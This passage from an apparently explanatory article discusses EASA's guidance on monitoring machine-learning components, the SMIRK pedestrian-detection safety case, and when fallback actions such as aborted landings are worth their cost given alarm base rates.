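The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that covers monitors like these. Torens and colleagues report that the 2024 version requires a system to monitor both its operating limits and inputs outside the training distribution. The operating limits are part of the operational design domain, EASA's term for the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. A range check on altitude covers the operating limits, but detecting inputs outside the training distribution requires some comparison with the training data.

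EASA is still developing its guidance. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a draft of the next version of its guidance, which extends to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The draft was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, lists questions a regulator might ask a developer. Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how does it connect to the safety assessment? How will the operator notice drift, declining performance or unexpected behaviour after deployment? Can people realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong? These questions concern the whole system. The paper calls for evidence in proportion to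 the risk and to how far people rely on the system, and it sets no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for a monitor.

A good account of what a learned detector adds would therefore include test results for each kind of unusual input, the hazard created by each miss and each false alarm, and the table of shared failures. SMIRK's safety case supplies much of the first two. The flight tests by Torens and colleagues show that a monitor of operating limits can run on a real aircraft, but the limits came partly from engineering judgement, so a developer would still have to show that the network works everywhere within them.

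### Fallback actions and their cost

An alarm only helps if the system has something safer to do. An air taxi can abort its landing and fly to another site. An aircraft can switch from a neural network to a conventional controller, an arrangement known as runtime assurance. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier account of SMIRK, describes a car that stops relying on the network and asks the driver to take over. That handover would be difficult in the later design, where the check begins less than four seconds before a collision. EASA warns more generally that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

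Fallbacks have risks of their own. An aborted landing uses energy, and a second one may leave the aircraft with fewer places to land. If an undetected error causes a loss C and the fallback causes a loss F, including its own risks, the fallback is worthwhile when the chance of an error is greater than F/C, assuming the fallback prevents the error. That threshold is 0.1% if an error is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, and 5% if it is 20 times as bad.

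This test is hard to pass when unusual inputs are rare. In the earlier base-rate example, only 0.7% of alarms were correct, so falling back after every alarm would be worthwhile only if an error were at least 140 times as harmful as an unnecessary fallback. This assumes the model would have been wrong on every unusual input flagged. If it would have been wrong on only 40% of them, the ratio rises to about 350.

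A system can use less disruptive fallbacks for weaker alarms, such as taking another image or slowing down, and reserve more disruptive ones for inputs that fail several checks. In SMIRK, by contrast, once the autoencoder has rejected an object, the system keeps ignoring it whatever later images show, so one false alarm can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. Letting a later image reverse the decision would reduce that risk, but would also give a traffic cone more chances to be mistaken for a pedestrian.

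Before giving a detector this kind of control, an operator can run it and record its alarms without acting on them. For cases where the correct answers later become known, the operator can then count how many errors the fallback would have prevented and how many correct decisions it would have interrupted.
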